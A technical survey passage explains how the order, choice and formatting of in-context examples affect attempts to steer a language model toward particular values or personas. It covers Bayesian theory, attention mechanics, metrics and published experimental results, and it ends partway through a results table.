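# How the order of in-context examples affects attempts to steer a language model's values and persona

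## Steering a model with examples, and the three things that can vary

A language model can adjust its answers to worked examples in the text it receives, with no change to the model itself. This is called in-context learning. Someone who wants product reviews sorted into positive and negative can paste in two labelled reviews and an unlabelled one, and the model will usually supply the missing label. The examples can also be opinions. Given a few survey questions with one respondent's answers, a model may answer the next question more as that respondent would. Researchers call this value steering when the target is a set of values, such as those of a country's population, and persona steering when the target is a person with a certain character or biography. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) mentions using steering to try out surveys before giving them to people and to fill social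 simulations with artificial participants.

A model's answers also depend on things that ought to be irrelevant. Reordering the examples may change the next answer even though the respondent is the same. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with right answers, such as sorting news by topic or solving school mathematics. There are few direct tests on values.

### From prompt to answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "Budapest" might become "Buda" and "pest" (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025, *Set-LLM*). Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it starts to answer. A base model is trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow instructions.

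A worked example in a prompt is called a demonstration. Lou, Zhang and Yin (2023), in *Large Language Model Instruction Following*, divide each demonstration into an input (such as a review), an output (such as the label "Positive") and a template, the fixed wording that joins them. A prompt with k demonstrations is called a k-shot prompt. A zero-shot prompt has none, and a many-shot prompt has dozens to thousands.

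Inside the model each token has a list of numbers that stands for it. Layer after layer, the model updates that list with a weighted average over the lists of other tokens, and attention is the name for this weighting. Most language models use causal attention, in which a token can draw only on itself and on earlier tokens. If Z_ij is the raw score for how much token i should draw on token j, the weight is

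A_ij = exp(Z_ij) / Σ_{k ≤ i} exp(Z_ik) for j ≤ i, and 0 for j > i.

The sum stops at i, so tokens later in the prompt cannot affect the result at that position. In a prompt with four demonstrations, the model processes the first without information about the others and the last with information about all three before it. Some models let each token in the prompt use information from both earlier and later tokens, and *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* (2024) reports that these models were less sensitive to the order of ten demonstrations than causal models were.

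Position encoding is the other place where order enters. According to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), attention by itself ignores word order, so designers add position information separately. Absolute encodings number the tokens from the start of the prompt, and relative encodings use the distance between two tokens. Even without position encoding, a causal model can reconstruct the order of its input from the causal rule alone, according to a proof by Kazemnejad and colleagues that Egressy and Stühmer cite.

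### One prompt, changed three ways

Here is a 4-shot prompt with an invented respondent:

```
Answer as this person would. Reply with A or B only.

Parents should choose what their children study.
A. Agree   B. Disagree
Answer: A

Religion should guide how people live.
A. Agree   B. Disagree
Answer: A

Most people can be trusted.
A. Agree   B. Disagree
Answer: B

The state should tax the rich more to help the poor.
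A. Agree   B. Disagree
Answer: B

When jobs are scarce, employers should favour citizens over immigrants.
A. Agree   B. Disagree
Answer:
```

Moving the statements on trust and taxes to the top leaves the respondent's four opinions unchanged, but the two answers nearest the open question are now "Agree" instead of "Disagree". If the model has a recency bias, meaning that the nearest demonstrations influence it most, its answer on jobs may move towards "Agree". Order sensitivity is how much the output changes when the demonstrations are reordered. Four demonstrations have 24 possible orders and ten have more than 3.6 million, so experimenters nearly always test a sample. Statisticians call examples exchangeable when their joint probability is the same in every order, so that the order carries no information. A set of answers from one respondent is normally meant to be exchangeable.

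We can also replace the statement on trust in the original prompt with another that the same person answered, such as "Science does more good than harm", to which they also answered "Disagree". The respondent is the same, but the model has different evidence about them. Selection sensitivity is how much the output changes as a result. Some of this change is legitimate, because a different set of answers can be more or less informative about attitudes to immigrants, whereas reordering the same answers adds no information about the person.

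Finally, keep all four statements and answers in their places and change only the layout:

```
"Parents should choose what their children study." -> agree
"Religion should guide how people live." -> agree
```

and so on down to the open question. Format sensitivity is the change in output that follows from layout, from labels (the letters A and B against the words) or from placement, for instance moving the instruction from the top of the prompt to the bottom.

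Experiments can easily run order and selection together. A researcher who draws a fresh random set of demonstrations usually gets a fresh random order with it, and a difference in the results could come from either. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, separate the two with a default order. For classification tasks they group the demonstrations by label, sort the labels alphabetically, and sort the examples alphabetically within each label. (The invented prompt follows this rule.) Every arrangement is then a fixed shuffle of the default order, and the same shuffle can apply to any set. With ten sets and ten shuffles they fill a grid of scores a_ij, where i is the set and j the shuffle:

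- order sensitivity = the standard deviation of a_ij across the shuffles of one set, averaged over the sets;
- selection sensitivity = the standard deviation of a_ij across the sets under one shuffle, averaged over the shuffles.

Their score is accuracy on 500 test questions. Value steering needs a different score in each cell of the grid, such as the share of answers that match the target respondent's.

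### The order of the answer choices is a separate matter

Studies of "order effects" in language models often concern the order of the choices within a single question, not the order of the demonstrations. In the invented prompt, this would mean printing "A. Disagree B. Agree" under the statement about jobs and leaving the demonstrations in place. A model that answers "A" both times has switched from agreeing to disagreeing. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) therefore counts changes by the content of the chosen option, not its letter.

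The effect of shuffling answer choices does not predict the effect of shuffling demonstrations. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, shuffled the answer choices for Google's Gemini-Pro 3.1 and Gemini-Flash 3, and the chosen option changed on 11% and 17% of items, respectively. In a smaller test, they shuffled demonstrations for the same two models, and answers changed on 0 to 0.5% of school mathematics problems and 32% to 54% of programming tasks. They suggest that the two differ because mathematics problems have unique answers, whereas many different programs can solve the same task. The mathematics and programming figures cover only two models.

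The two orders can also interact. The last two answers in the invented prompt are both "Disagree" and both "B". If the model then answers "B", it may be continuing the respondent's tendency to disagree or just repeating the letter. Reversing the choices under the final statement alone would help to tell these apart. An experiment on values that never varies the order of the choices does not resolve this ambiguity.

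### Drawing out a skill and overriding a default

Demonstrations do two different jobs. In the review example, the model can already tell praise from complaint, so the demonstrations mostly show which task is meant and what the reply should look like. *When Context Sticks* (2026) summarises the best-known evidence for this, which is that replacing the correct labels with random ones often causes only a modest drop in accuracy on classification and multiple-choice tasks. Much of the benefit of demonstrations may therefore come from showing the model the set of labels and the format.

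Randomising the answers in the survey prompt, by contrast, removes the only information about who the respondent is. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) calls this second use of examples in-context steerability: the model has to use new information in the prompt to override its default and move to an unfamiliar pattern of answers. In the paper's Bayesian description, the model should consider many possible respondents before it sees any demonstrations, and each answer should shift their probabilities by the right amount. A strong prior belief in one correct answer helps with arithmetic but hinders steering. The paper also found that ordinary instruction tuning often weakened steering while mostly preserving the first use, retrieving a skill the model already has. Evidence from classification and mathematics concerns that first use, so it should be applied to steering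 with care. Order effects may be larger or smaller when the model has only the demonstrations to go on.

*Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (2024) defines steerability as the extent to which a model can move along a given dimension. It cites work in which models were harder to steer towards personas with unlikely combinations of traits. The invented respondent, who is religious and opposes redistribution, might therefore be easier to imitate than one who is religious and wants much higher taxes.

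### Choosing a target

Unlike a mathematics problem, a question about immigration doesn't come with a correct answer, so the experimenter has to choose among several ways to define success.

One way to steer a model with examples is to use a group's survey results. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers with those of demographic groups in Pew Research Center polls. It tested each model with and without information about a group in the prompt. In one version, the information was an earlier survey question with its answer, which is a kind of 1-shot prompt. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) used five related questions, each with the group's distribution of answers. It chose them from the ten most similar questions, keeping the five whose answer distributions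 differed most so that a model could not succeed by copying. The target can be the group's whole distribution of answers or just the majority answer, and the choice matters when opinion is closely divided, such as 55 to 45.

Another option is to steer toward one real person. Sorensen and colleagues include individual respondents to the World Values Survey, a long-running international questionnaire, and ask models to predict a person's next answer from up to 21 of that person's other answers. Each question then has an unambiguous target, but people are not perfectly consistent, so even an ideal predictor would miss some answers.

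The third is a description of a trait or persona, with demonstrations written to fit it. The target is then only as accurate as somebody's judgement of what an agreeable person or a libertarian would say.

Prompts in this field can include examples that only show the answer format and aren't meant to steer the model. In the persona condition of Liu and colleagues, the instruction names the group, and five examples from a random group follow to show the format. When models are asked to state percentages, Liu and colleagues also instruct them not to follow the distributions in these examples. Whether models fully comply needs testing, and the order of such examples could matter too.

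### Measuring the outcome

The simplest measure is agreement with the target, the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer matches the target's answer. On a graded scale, this measure counts a near miss the same as a complete miss. Liu and colleagues therefore also use a soft accuracy of 1 − |i − j| / (n − 1), where i and j are the positions of the two answers on an n-point scale. An answer one step from the target's on a four-point scale scores 2/3.

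When the target is a distribution, studies measure how far the model's distribution is from it. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions across all options, and runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). For scale, Meister and colleagues asked people to estimate how their own demographic group had answered political survey questions. The estimates were on average 0.297 from the truth with only the group named and 0.283 with five example questions. Jensen-Shannon divergence, which Sorensen and colleagues use, compares each distribution with the average of the two and is also 0 when they are identical.

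Neither measure accounts for the order of the scale. Suppose everyone in a group chooses "strongly agree", one model puts all its probability on "agree", and another puts it all on "strongly disagree". Both models have a total variation distance of 1 from the group. The Wasserstein distance W measures how many steps along the scale the probability would have to move to match the group, and the alignment score based on it is 1 − W / (n − 1), where n is the number of points on the scale. On a four-point scale, the model that chose "agree" scores 0.67 and the other scores 0.

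Any distance also depends on how the model's distribution is obtained. An experimenter can read off the probabilities of the option letters or ask the model to state percentages. Liu and colleagues found that the two methods gave different most likely answers for 37% of World Values Survey questions, averaged over three models. Stated percentages scored better but tended to be spread too evenly over the options, which helps the score when the human answers are also spread evenly. Without steering, the stated percentages of OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct matched Mongolia second best among 66 countries and regions, apparently because Mongolian opinion is divided almost equally among the options.

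The most direct measure of sensitivity is the flip rate, the share of questions on which the model's answer changes when the order of the examples does. It needs no target, which is an advantage when studying values. Adding orders to a test can raise the rate but never lower it, so the six-order figures of Paruchuri and colleagues are not comparable with two-order figures from elsewhere. Models can also change their answers when the order stays the same. To correct for this, Paruchuri and colleagues send the identical prompt six times and subtract the resulting flip rate from the rate under shuffling. In a test that shuffled medical images, Gemini-Flash 3 flipped on 14% of items, compared with 10% when the order was fixed. For Gemini-Pro 3.1, the figures were 10% and 3%.

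A flip means only that the model's top answer changed. A fall in the probability of "Agree" from 51% to 49% counts as a flip, but a fall from 95% to 55% does not. Measuring the distance between the model's answer distributions under the two orders would detect the larger shift.

A total score can stay nearly the same while many individual answers flip. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026), a study of models that locate items on a computer screen, reports that a change of visual style flipped 698 of 4,680 predictions. Of these, 378 went from right to wrong and 320 from wrong to right, so accuracy barely changed. For the same reason, *Stable Scores, Unstable Answers* (2026) reports both the flip rate and the gap between the best and worst accuracy across the same ten orders of answer choices. The gap can never exceed the flip rate, because a question whose answer never changes adds the same amount to every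 score. A steered model could therefore match a respondent on 70% of questions in each of two orders, yet give answers that describe two noticeably different people.

A low flip rate is also ambiguous. Ok and colleagues note that a model can settle firmly on a wrong option. In value steering, a model can be stable even more easily by ignoring the demonstrations. If it gave its default opinion on jobs and immigrants regardless of the four answers shown before the question, it would never flip, but it would not have been steered. The flip rate therefore means little for values without a measure of agreement, and preferably the zero-shot score as well.

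## Theory: why order should not matter, and why it does

If reordering the examples changes a model's answer, the change is an error only if the answer should have stayed the same. When the examples are a person's survey answers, the usual reason to expect no change comes from Bayesian statistics, which treats the survey answers as evidence about that person and reaches the same conclusion whatever order they come in.

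### Demonstrations as evidence about a person

On the Bayesian account, a steered model has a probability for each kind of person who might be answering, and the demonstrations change those probabilities. If c is one such persona and y_1 to y_k are the answers in the prompt, then

P(c | y_1, ..., y_k) ∝ P(c) × P(y_1 | c) × ... × P(y_k | c).

P(c) is the prior, the probability of the persona before any demonstrations. Each other factor is a likelihood, the probability that such a person would give that answer to that question. The posterior is the product of these factors, scaled so that the probabilities of all personas sum to 1. Factors can be multiplied in any order, so the order of the demonstrations does not affect the posterior. This assumes that the answers are exchangeable, which here means that, for a given persona, no answer depends on the other answers or on its place in the list.

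The invented respondent agreed with the statements on parents and religion and disagreed with those on trust and taxes. Suppose only two personas are possible, a religious communitarian and a secular individualist, with equal priors. Suppose also that the communitarian is four times as likely as the individualist to give each of the first two answers, and half as likely to give each of the last two. The likelihood ratios are then 4, 4, 1/2 and 1/2. Their product is 4 in all 24 orders, so the odds are always 4 to 1 in favor of the communitarian, a probability of 0.80.

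Now add a recency bias. On a base-2 logarithmic scale the four answers contribute +2, +2, −1 and −1. Give them weights of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 from the oldest to the newest:

- parents and religion first, as in the original prompt: 0.5 + 1 − 0.75 − 1 = −0.25, so the odds are 2^−0.25 ≈ 0.84 and the probability is about 0.46;
- parents and religion last: −0.25 − 0.5 + 1.5 + 2 = 2.75, so the odds are 2^2.75 ≈ 6.7 and the probability is about 0.87.

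The same four opinions point weakly to the individualist in one order and strongly to the communitarian in the other. If the communitarian would agree with the statement on jobs with probability 0.7 and the individualist with probability 0.3, the predicted chance of "Agree" is 0.62 without the bias. With the bias, it is 0.48 in the first order and 0.65 in the second, so the order changes the model's top answer.

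Training can bring a network close to the unbiased ideal. In experiments for *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023), transformers (the kind of network behind most language models) learned to solve regression problems with exchangeable examples and performed equally well whatever the order. But language models learn from ordinary text, where order usually matters, and they fall short of the ideal. One test uses the martingale property, which exchangeability requires. If a model draws the next answer from its own predictions and adds it to the prompt, its forecast for later answers should stay the same on average. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) applied this test to language models. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that such results rule out exact Bayesian inference in current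 models.

Chlon and colleagues also argue that a model can violate the rule and still predict nearly as well as a Bayesian. They gave Qwen2.5-7B random sequences of 0s and 1s to continue, and mixed 1% of a uniform distribution into its probabilities. After 256 symbols, its log loss was only 0.020 bits per symbol higher than that of the exact Bayesian predictions. This is reassuring for long sequences of simple symbols, but a steering prompt has perhaps five or twenty answers, each about something different, and there is no exact Bayesian answer to compare with.

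### A model of persona steering that counts examples

The Bayesian account has had its closest test on personas in work by Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They used sets of 1,000 statements written to fit a persona, such as a psychopath, a narcissist or a moral nihilist. Each demonstration asks whether a statement is something the model would say and gives the persona's answer, "Yes" or "No". "Yes" fits the persona for half of the statements and "No" for the other half, so always answering "Yes" would not work. The number of demonstrations, N, ran from 0 to 128. Their formula for the probability of the persona's answer is

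log odds = b + γN^(1−α), with probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−log odds)).

Here b is the log prior odds, which is negative for a persona that the model rarely adopts unprompted. γ is the strength of the evidence, and α makes the total evidence grow more slowly than the number of demonstrations. The probability follows a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, and reaches 0.50 at N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)) demonstrations. With invented values of b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the probability is 0.12 after 4 demonstrations, 0.50 after 16 and 0.88 after 36.

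Bigelow and colleagues also varied activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations. In their account, this shifts b. Across both kinds of intervention, their predictions for held-out data correlated with the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B at 0.98, averaged over five personas. In the larger Llama-3.1-70B, the curve rose much sooner, after only a few examples.

The formula predicts no order effect because its evidence term depends on how many answers fit the persona and how many do not, and no term depends on their positions. The data could not have shown an effect like the one in the worked case, because every demonstration fitted the persona and Bigelow and colleagues averaged over 100 random sequences of examples for each setting. They note that the formula fits averages of the model's behaviour better than the raw data. Reordering the examples in a single prompt could therefore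 still change the model's behaviour greatly, despite the correlation of 0.98.

The sigmoid suggests that an order effect would be easiest to notice near the halfway point. If reordering shifts the log odds by 1, a probability of 0.50 rises to 0.73, but a probability of 0.98 rises only to 0.99. A strong prior can hide the effect in the same way. If the prior odds in the worked case were 100 to 1 against the communitarian, the two orders would give probabilities of 0.008 and 0.063, and the top answer would stay the same.

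There is some evidence for this outside value steering. *Task Schema and Binding* (2025) tested eight kinds of task with the demonstrations in 24 orders each, and reports that order mattered more for new or arbitrary tasks than for those where the model had strong prior knowledge. With values, stability across orders may just mean that the demonstrations are not steering the model.

### How order enters the computation

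Adding up log likelihood ratios treats every demonstration alike, but a language model with causal attention does not. If the statement about parents moves from first place to third, the model's representation of it can also depend on the two demonstrations now before it. The final position, where the model produces its answer, can draw on all four demonstrations in either order, but their representations and their distances from the question change.

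Chlon and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of position numbers in Qwen2.5-7B. They kept the weights and text the same but restarted the numbering at each demonstration, so the position encoding no longer indicated where each demonstration came in the sequence. On a prediction task with exchangeable examples, the variance between orders fell about 21-fold, and prediction became slightly worse. Giving each demonstration a random starting number did not reduce the variance.

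They also trained small transformers from scratch with and without position encoding. Without it, the variance between orders was zero to within rounding error, and they conclude that the encoding, not the architecture, causes order sensitivity. That seems too strong for ordinary language models. The small transformers pooled information over all positions before predicting, which ignores order when there is no encoding. A causal language model predicts from the last position and can recover order from the causal rule alone. The experiment with restarted numbering is better evidence for language models, and there some of the variance remained.

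The position of a demonstration also affects how the model represents the prompt internally. In *Rapid Selection and Ordering of In-Context Demonstrations via Prompt Embedding Clustering*, Pham, Le and colleagues (2025) tested all 120 orders of five demonstrations with the same question. For each order, they recorded the final layer's vector at the last token, which the model uses to compute its next word. Prompts with the same first demonstration tended to have similar vectors, and so did prompts with the same last demonstration, though usually less strongly. As a check, they measured how much small changes in each tenth of the prompt affected this vector, and found the largest effects at the two ends. The tasks included labelling sentiment, identifying languages, reversing strings of letters and arithmetic, but none involved opinions.

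The steady recency bias in the worked case is therefore only one possible pattern. If both ends of the prompt have extra influence, moving an answer from the middle to the top could matter as much as moving it to the bottom.

Pham and colleagues give a partial proof that the beginning of a prompt influences the result. In an idealised causal transformer, the vectors of all tokens move towards a single point as they pass through the layers. The first token can attend only to itself, so later tokens don't affect where its vector ends up, and their vectors converge to the same point. Two prompts with the same first token should therefore reach the same final vector. The proof assumes that each layer contains only a simplified form of attention and that the starting vectors all lie in the same half of a sphere.

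The result also predicts more convergence than anyone observes. All 24 orders of the invented prompt begin with the same word, "Answer". Taken literally, the result implies that they would all converge, along with every other prompt that starts with that word. Real models have a limited number of layers and also perform other computations. In Qwen2.5-72B, the last token gave 80% to 90% of its attention to the first token in the first 40 layers, but much less after that.

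Pham and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch and found that the beginning of the prompt had extra influence only when the models used causal attention. The influence of the end depended on the combination of causal attention and the type of position encoding, but they did not determine the mechanism.

A model can attend heavily to the first token without using the first demonstration to answer. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) found that because attention weights must sum to one, some parts of the model put theirs on the first token, whatever it is, when they have nothing to retrieve. They traced how three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters label a sentence after up to twelve demonstrations with labels such as "foo" and "bar". Attention heads, which are units within a layer that each compute their own attention weights, do this labelling.

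In Qwen3-4B, about ninety "reader" heads compare the new sentence's class with the class stored at each earlier label, and copy the labels that match. These heads attend more to later demonstrations. Their attention score rises by between 0.5 and 0.85 from the first demonstration to the last, which multiplies the attention weight by about 1.6 to 2.3 if all else is equal. About two dozen "brake" heads work against the most recent label. When Gao and Gao disabled the brakes, the model became biased towards the last label in the prompt.

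With the brakes working, shuffling twelve demonstrations did not change the average margin between the right and the wrong label. But on half of the prompts, it moved the margin by more than one unit of natural log odds, enough to raise a probability of 50% above 73% or lower it below 27%. Order can therefore determine many individual answers even when a model has no order bias on average.

It is unclear how far the circuit carries over to opinions. Its readers look up similar examples, and the account doesn't require a hidden persona. A model working this way might answer the question about jobs based mainly on the most similar earlier statement. "Agree" and "Disagree" also have meanings, unlike "foo" and "bar", and Gao and Gao found that the influence of a label's ordinary meaning comes from outside the circuit. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026)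 does report a recency bias in demonstrations of conduct.

### Can the model put the examples in order itself?

A model could avoid order effects by first rearranging the demonstrations internally into some standard order, such as alphabetical. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (Alur, Hays and colleagues, 2025) proves that one kind of transformer cannot do this, whatever its depth. The proof holds even when the model is given both the shuffled list and an exact description of the shuffle, which makes the task easier than it would be in practice. For any setting of the weights and any shuffle that moves at least one item, the model fails to restore at least one list.

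A model with causal attention cannot undo a shuffle, because that would require moving at least one item to an earlier position, and nothing at an earlier position can depend on a later one.

The theorem covers only causal attention layers with a simplified position encoding. It leaves out the feed-forward layers that process each token separately in a real model, and it requires the sorted list to appear within the space that the input occupies. Alur and colleagues show that two layers can sort the list if every token can attend to every other, and that two causal layers can do so if blank "scratch" tokens follow the input, because the sorted list can then go there. They suggest that the text a model writes while reasoning may serve as such space.

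A model can also be invariant to order without sorting its examples. In the worked case, the Bayesian can add the four numbers in any order. The final position of a causal model has access to all four demonstrations, so the theorem does not prevent it from computing such a total. The theorem rules out one natural way to achieve permutation invariance in a simplified model, but gives no reason to think that a deployed model must be sensitive to order. Designers can also build the invariance into the architecture.

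### Averaging over orders

Running the prompt with its examples in every order and averaging the predictions removes the order dependence without changing the model. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026) prove in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* that this averaging never raises the expected squared error. For a predictor M and k examples, let S[M] be the equally weighted average of M's predictions over all k! orders. Then R(S[M]) ≤ R(M), where R is the expected squared error.

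The proof uses the fact that squared error is convex, so the error of an average prediction is at most the average of the individual errors. The theorem also assumes that the examples for a given task are independent draws from the same distribution. This makes them exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, so the expected error averaged over the orders equals the expected error of using M once. The result applies to the expected loss over many tasks and sets of examples, so a particular order can still beat the average prediction on a particular question.

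Averaging over orders removes the scatter between them but leaves any error they share, as the biased rule in the worked case shows. The rule does not distinguish between the two supporting answers or between the two opposing ones, so the 24 orders reduce to six patterns. These give probabilities of 0.46, 0.59, 0.70, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.87 for the communitarian, with an average of 0.69. Measured from the correct 0.80, the mean squared error falls from 0.031 for a single random order to 0.013 for the average. One of the six patterns happens to be exactly right, but a user would not know which. The average is still too low because the biased rule discounts three of the four answers in every order, and averaging cannot restore the discounted evidence.

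Chlon and colleagues prove a similar result for log loss, which suits a model that outputs probabilities. Let b be the ideal distribution over answers, which does not depend on order, let q_g be the model's distribution under order g, and let q̄ be the average of q_g over orders. KL(b‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra log loss from predicting with q when b is correct. Then

average of KL(b‖q_g) = KL(b‖q̄) + J, with J ≥ 0.

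J is the extra log loss from using one order instead of the average. The result holds for any distribution over admissible orders, so a user can average over a sample of orders instead of all k! orders. The extra loss can be small. On 1,200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with eight demonstrations and 16 random orders for each question, averaging reduced the log loss of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.7235 to 0.7212, and accuracy did not change significantly.

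A corollary is more useful for values, where nobody knows b. For any b that ignores order, the mean squared total variation distance between the model's answers under two random orders is at most twice the average of KL(b‖q_g), measured in nats. Suppose a steered model's answers under two random orders differ by a root mean square of 0.2 in total variation. Its average error must then be at least 0.02 nats of log loss, whatever the respondent really thinks. Order sensitivity therefore gives a lower bound on the error even when the target is unknown, but no upper bound.

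### Old examples that interfere with new ones

A prompt may also switch from one persona to another partway through, for instance when a user changes the persona in a long conversation. *When Context Sticks* examines such switches in small transformers, using mathematical functions in place of personas. Each prompt gave up to 20 examples of a linear function, then up to 20 of a quadratic one, and the model had to predict a new value of the quadratic. Adding linear examples generally raised the error, while adding quadratic examples lowered it, though each extra quadratic example helped less than the one before. The same pattern appeared when the quadratic examples came first and the model had to predict a value of the linear function.

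The training schedule affected how well the models recovered. Those trained first on linear functions and then only on quadratic ones recovered fastest when the switch was to quadratics, though they had become worse at linear functions. Models that received both kinds in random order throughout training recovered least. As an exception to the general pattern, a few linear examples could reduce the error of the models trained in sequence when the prompt contained very few quadratic ones.

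This shows interference, which is not quite the same as order sensitivity. The experiment mostly varies how many examples of each kind the prompt contains, whereas a test of order would rearrange the same examples. The training prompts also never switched function partway through. Training therefore gave the model no evidence that switches happen, and a Bayesian reasoner who had seen the same prompts would also give weight to the early examples. The researchers limit their conclusions to simplified settings and make no quantitative claim about large language models.

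Other work finds that models forget early examples. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) reports, from theory and experiments, that attention weights decay with distance and that performance drops more on earlier tasks as later ones are added. The two findings are compatible. In the worked case, where the weights range from 0.25 to 1, the oldest answer still affects the result, so it interferes if the persona has changed. If the persona has stayed the same, the model has partly forgotten that answer, because it counts for only a quarter of its proper value.

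Some researchers depart further from the Bayesian picture and treat the demonstrations as a form of training, in which each example changes the model's state before it processes the next, so order should matter. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) tested this idea with demonstrations that include written reasoning. As the number of demonstrations grew, accuracy varied more between orders on reasoning tasks, but the variation stayed low on other tasks. These experiments do not show whether adopting a persona is more like following a line of reasoning or classifying sentences. If it is more like reasoning, adding demonstrations might not remove order sensitivity.

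### When the latest example should count for more

The argument for invariance depends on exchangeability, and some records of opinion are not exchangeable. Suppose the four answers in the worked case come from yearly interviews, and the person has a 10% chance each year of switching from one persona to the other. A Bayesian would then update the probability after each answer and allow for a possible switch before the next. The probability that the person was a communitarian at the last interview is 0.51 if the answers on parents and religion came first, and 0.85 if they came last.

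These figures are close to the 0.46 and 0.87 that the arbitrary recency weights produced. Nearly the same behaviour is therefore a mistake when the examples come from one questionnaire and correct when they come from a series of interviews, and we cannot tell which it is from the model's answers alone. For the interviews, averaging over orders would erase the evidence that the person had changed.

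Wakayama and Suzuki note that their results may fail when the distribution drifts within a prompt or when someone chooses the examples adaptively, as when an interviewer picks each question based on the last answer. Even a single questionnaire may not be perfectly exchangeable, since an earlier question can influence how a person answers a later one. The original order then carries a little information about what the answers mean.

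Chlon and colleagues built a task in which order matters because the first demonstration has a special role. When they again restarted the position numbers at each demonstration, the log loss rose from 0.12 to 0.66. The same change had removed most of the unwanted variation when the examples were exchangeable. A general-purpose model needs to use order in some prompts and disregard it in others, but a bare list of questions and answers does not indicate which.

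In conversation, a later statement often corrects an earlier one. It may therefore be reasonable for a model trained on human text to give more weight to recent examples unless the prompt indicates otherwise. This is a conjecture, but it affects how to test for order sensitivity. An experimenter who wants to count every change under reordering as an error should take all the demonstrations from one sitting and say so in the prompt.

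## Experiments that reorder examples on tasks with right answers

When the examples in a prompt are film reviews labelled positive or negative, their order should barely affect how a model labels a new review. If the model's answer changes when the examples are reordered, it was wrong in at least one order. Each test review has a known label, so an experimenter can count how many answers a bad order makes wrong.

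### The first measurements

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) drew ten sets of four demonstrations from SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, and ran a 2.7-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-3 on each set in all 24 orders. Changing only the order could move accuracy from 54.3%, barely better than guessing, to 93.4%, close to the best systems of the time. With only two demonstrations, one negative and one positive, accuracy was 88.5% when the negative review came first and 51.3% when it came second.

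Zhao and colleagues traced much of this to recency bias. After two positive reviews and then two negative ones, the model strongly favoured "Negative". After three positive reviews followed by one negative review, it answered "Negative" almost 90% of the time, so the last label outweighed the majority. The bias also appeared when the model saw four completed facts, such as people's birthplaces, and had to complete a fifth. It repeated the answers from the first two examples about 8 percentage points too often, the third example's answer 14 points too often, and the fourth's 16 points too often.

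A biased model could still distinguish good reviews from bad. Zhao and colleagues found that one prompt made the model answer "Positive" too often, but that raising the probability threshold for that answer from the usual 0.5 to 0.68 would have made it 94% accurate. The demonstrations had shifted the model's probabilities in the same direction and left the ranking of the reviews largely intact. Zhao and colleagues propose calibration, which tries to undo such shifts.

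*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) found a similar spread in accuracy on SST-2, from about 50% to more than 85%, using GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of several sizes. Bad orders usually made a model give one label far too often, but the paper found no order that was good for every model. The accuracy rankings of the 24 orders for the 2.7-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 had a correlation of only 0.05. One order scored 88.7% with a GPT-2 model of 1.5 billion parameters and 51.6% with one of 0.8 billion. The pattern of labels, such as two negatives followed by two positives, didn't predict accuracy consistently either. If recency bias were equally strong in every model, the same label patterns should have done well in all of them.

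Larger models were steadier only on some tasks. On SST-2, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 averaged 78.0% with a standard deviation of 10.7 points, and the 175-billion-parameter version averaged 93.9% with a standard deviation of 0.6. On the task of separating subjective sentences from objective ones, the larger model averaged 71.2% with a standard deviation of 7.3. Accuracy near 94% leaves little room for variation, so the steadiness on SST-2 may reflect the task more than the model. Lu and colleagues could afford only two sets of demonstrations and twelve orders for the largest model, so its results are rough.

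Later papers sometimes misreport this work. Li and colleagues say Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 relied too much on early examples, but Zhao and colleagues reported the opposite, a recency bias. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, credit Lu and colleagues with results on arithmetic and commonsense reasoning, but all eleven tasks Lu and colleagues used were text classification.

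### Order compared with selection

The gap between the best and worst orders overstates the variation to expect from picking an order at random. Li and colleagues measured the typical variation, using their grid of ten sets of demonstrations and ten shuffles. Order sensitivity is again the standard deviation of accuracy across shuffles of one set, averaged over sets. Selection sensitivity is the standard deviation across sets under one shuffle, averaged over shuffles. They tested fourteen open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, and GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI.

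Order sensitivity averaged 0.0197, or about 2 percentage points of accuracy, and selection sensitivity averaged 0.0225. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a standard deviation of 2 points means the best and worst of ten random orders differ by about 6 points. That is much less than the 39 points between the extremes in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, but enough to reverse many comparisons between models.

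The averages for each task, in percentage points, were:

| Task | Demonstrations | Order sensitivity | Selection sensitivity | Selection ÷ order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | 8 | 2.73 | 2.75 | 1.01 |
| DBPedia (encyclopedia categories) | 28 | 2.68 | 3.08 | 1.15 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam) | 8 | 1.72 | 2.06 | 1.20 |
| NYT Locations | 20 | 1.89 | 2.16 | 1.14 |
| NYT Topics | 18 | 2.29 | 2.23 | 0.97 |
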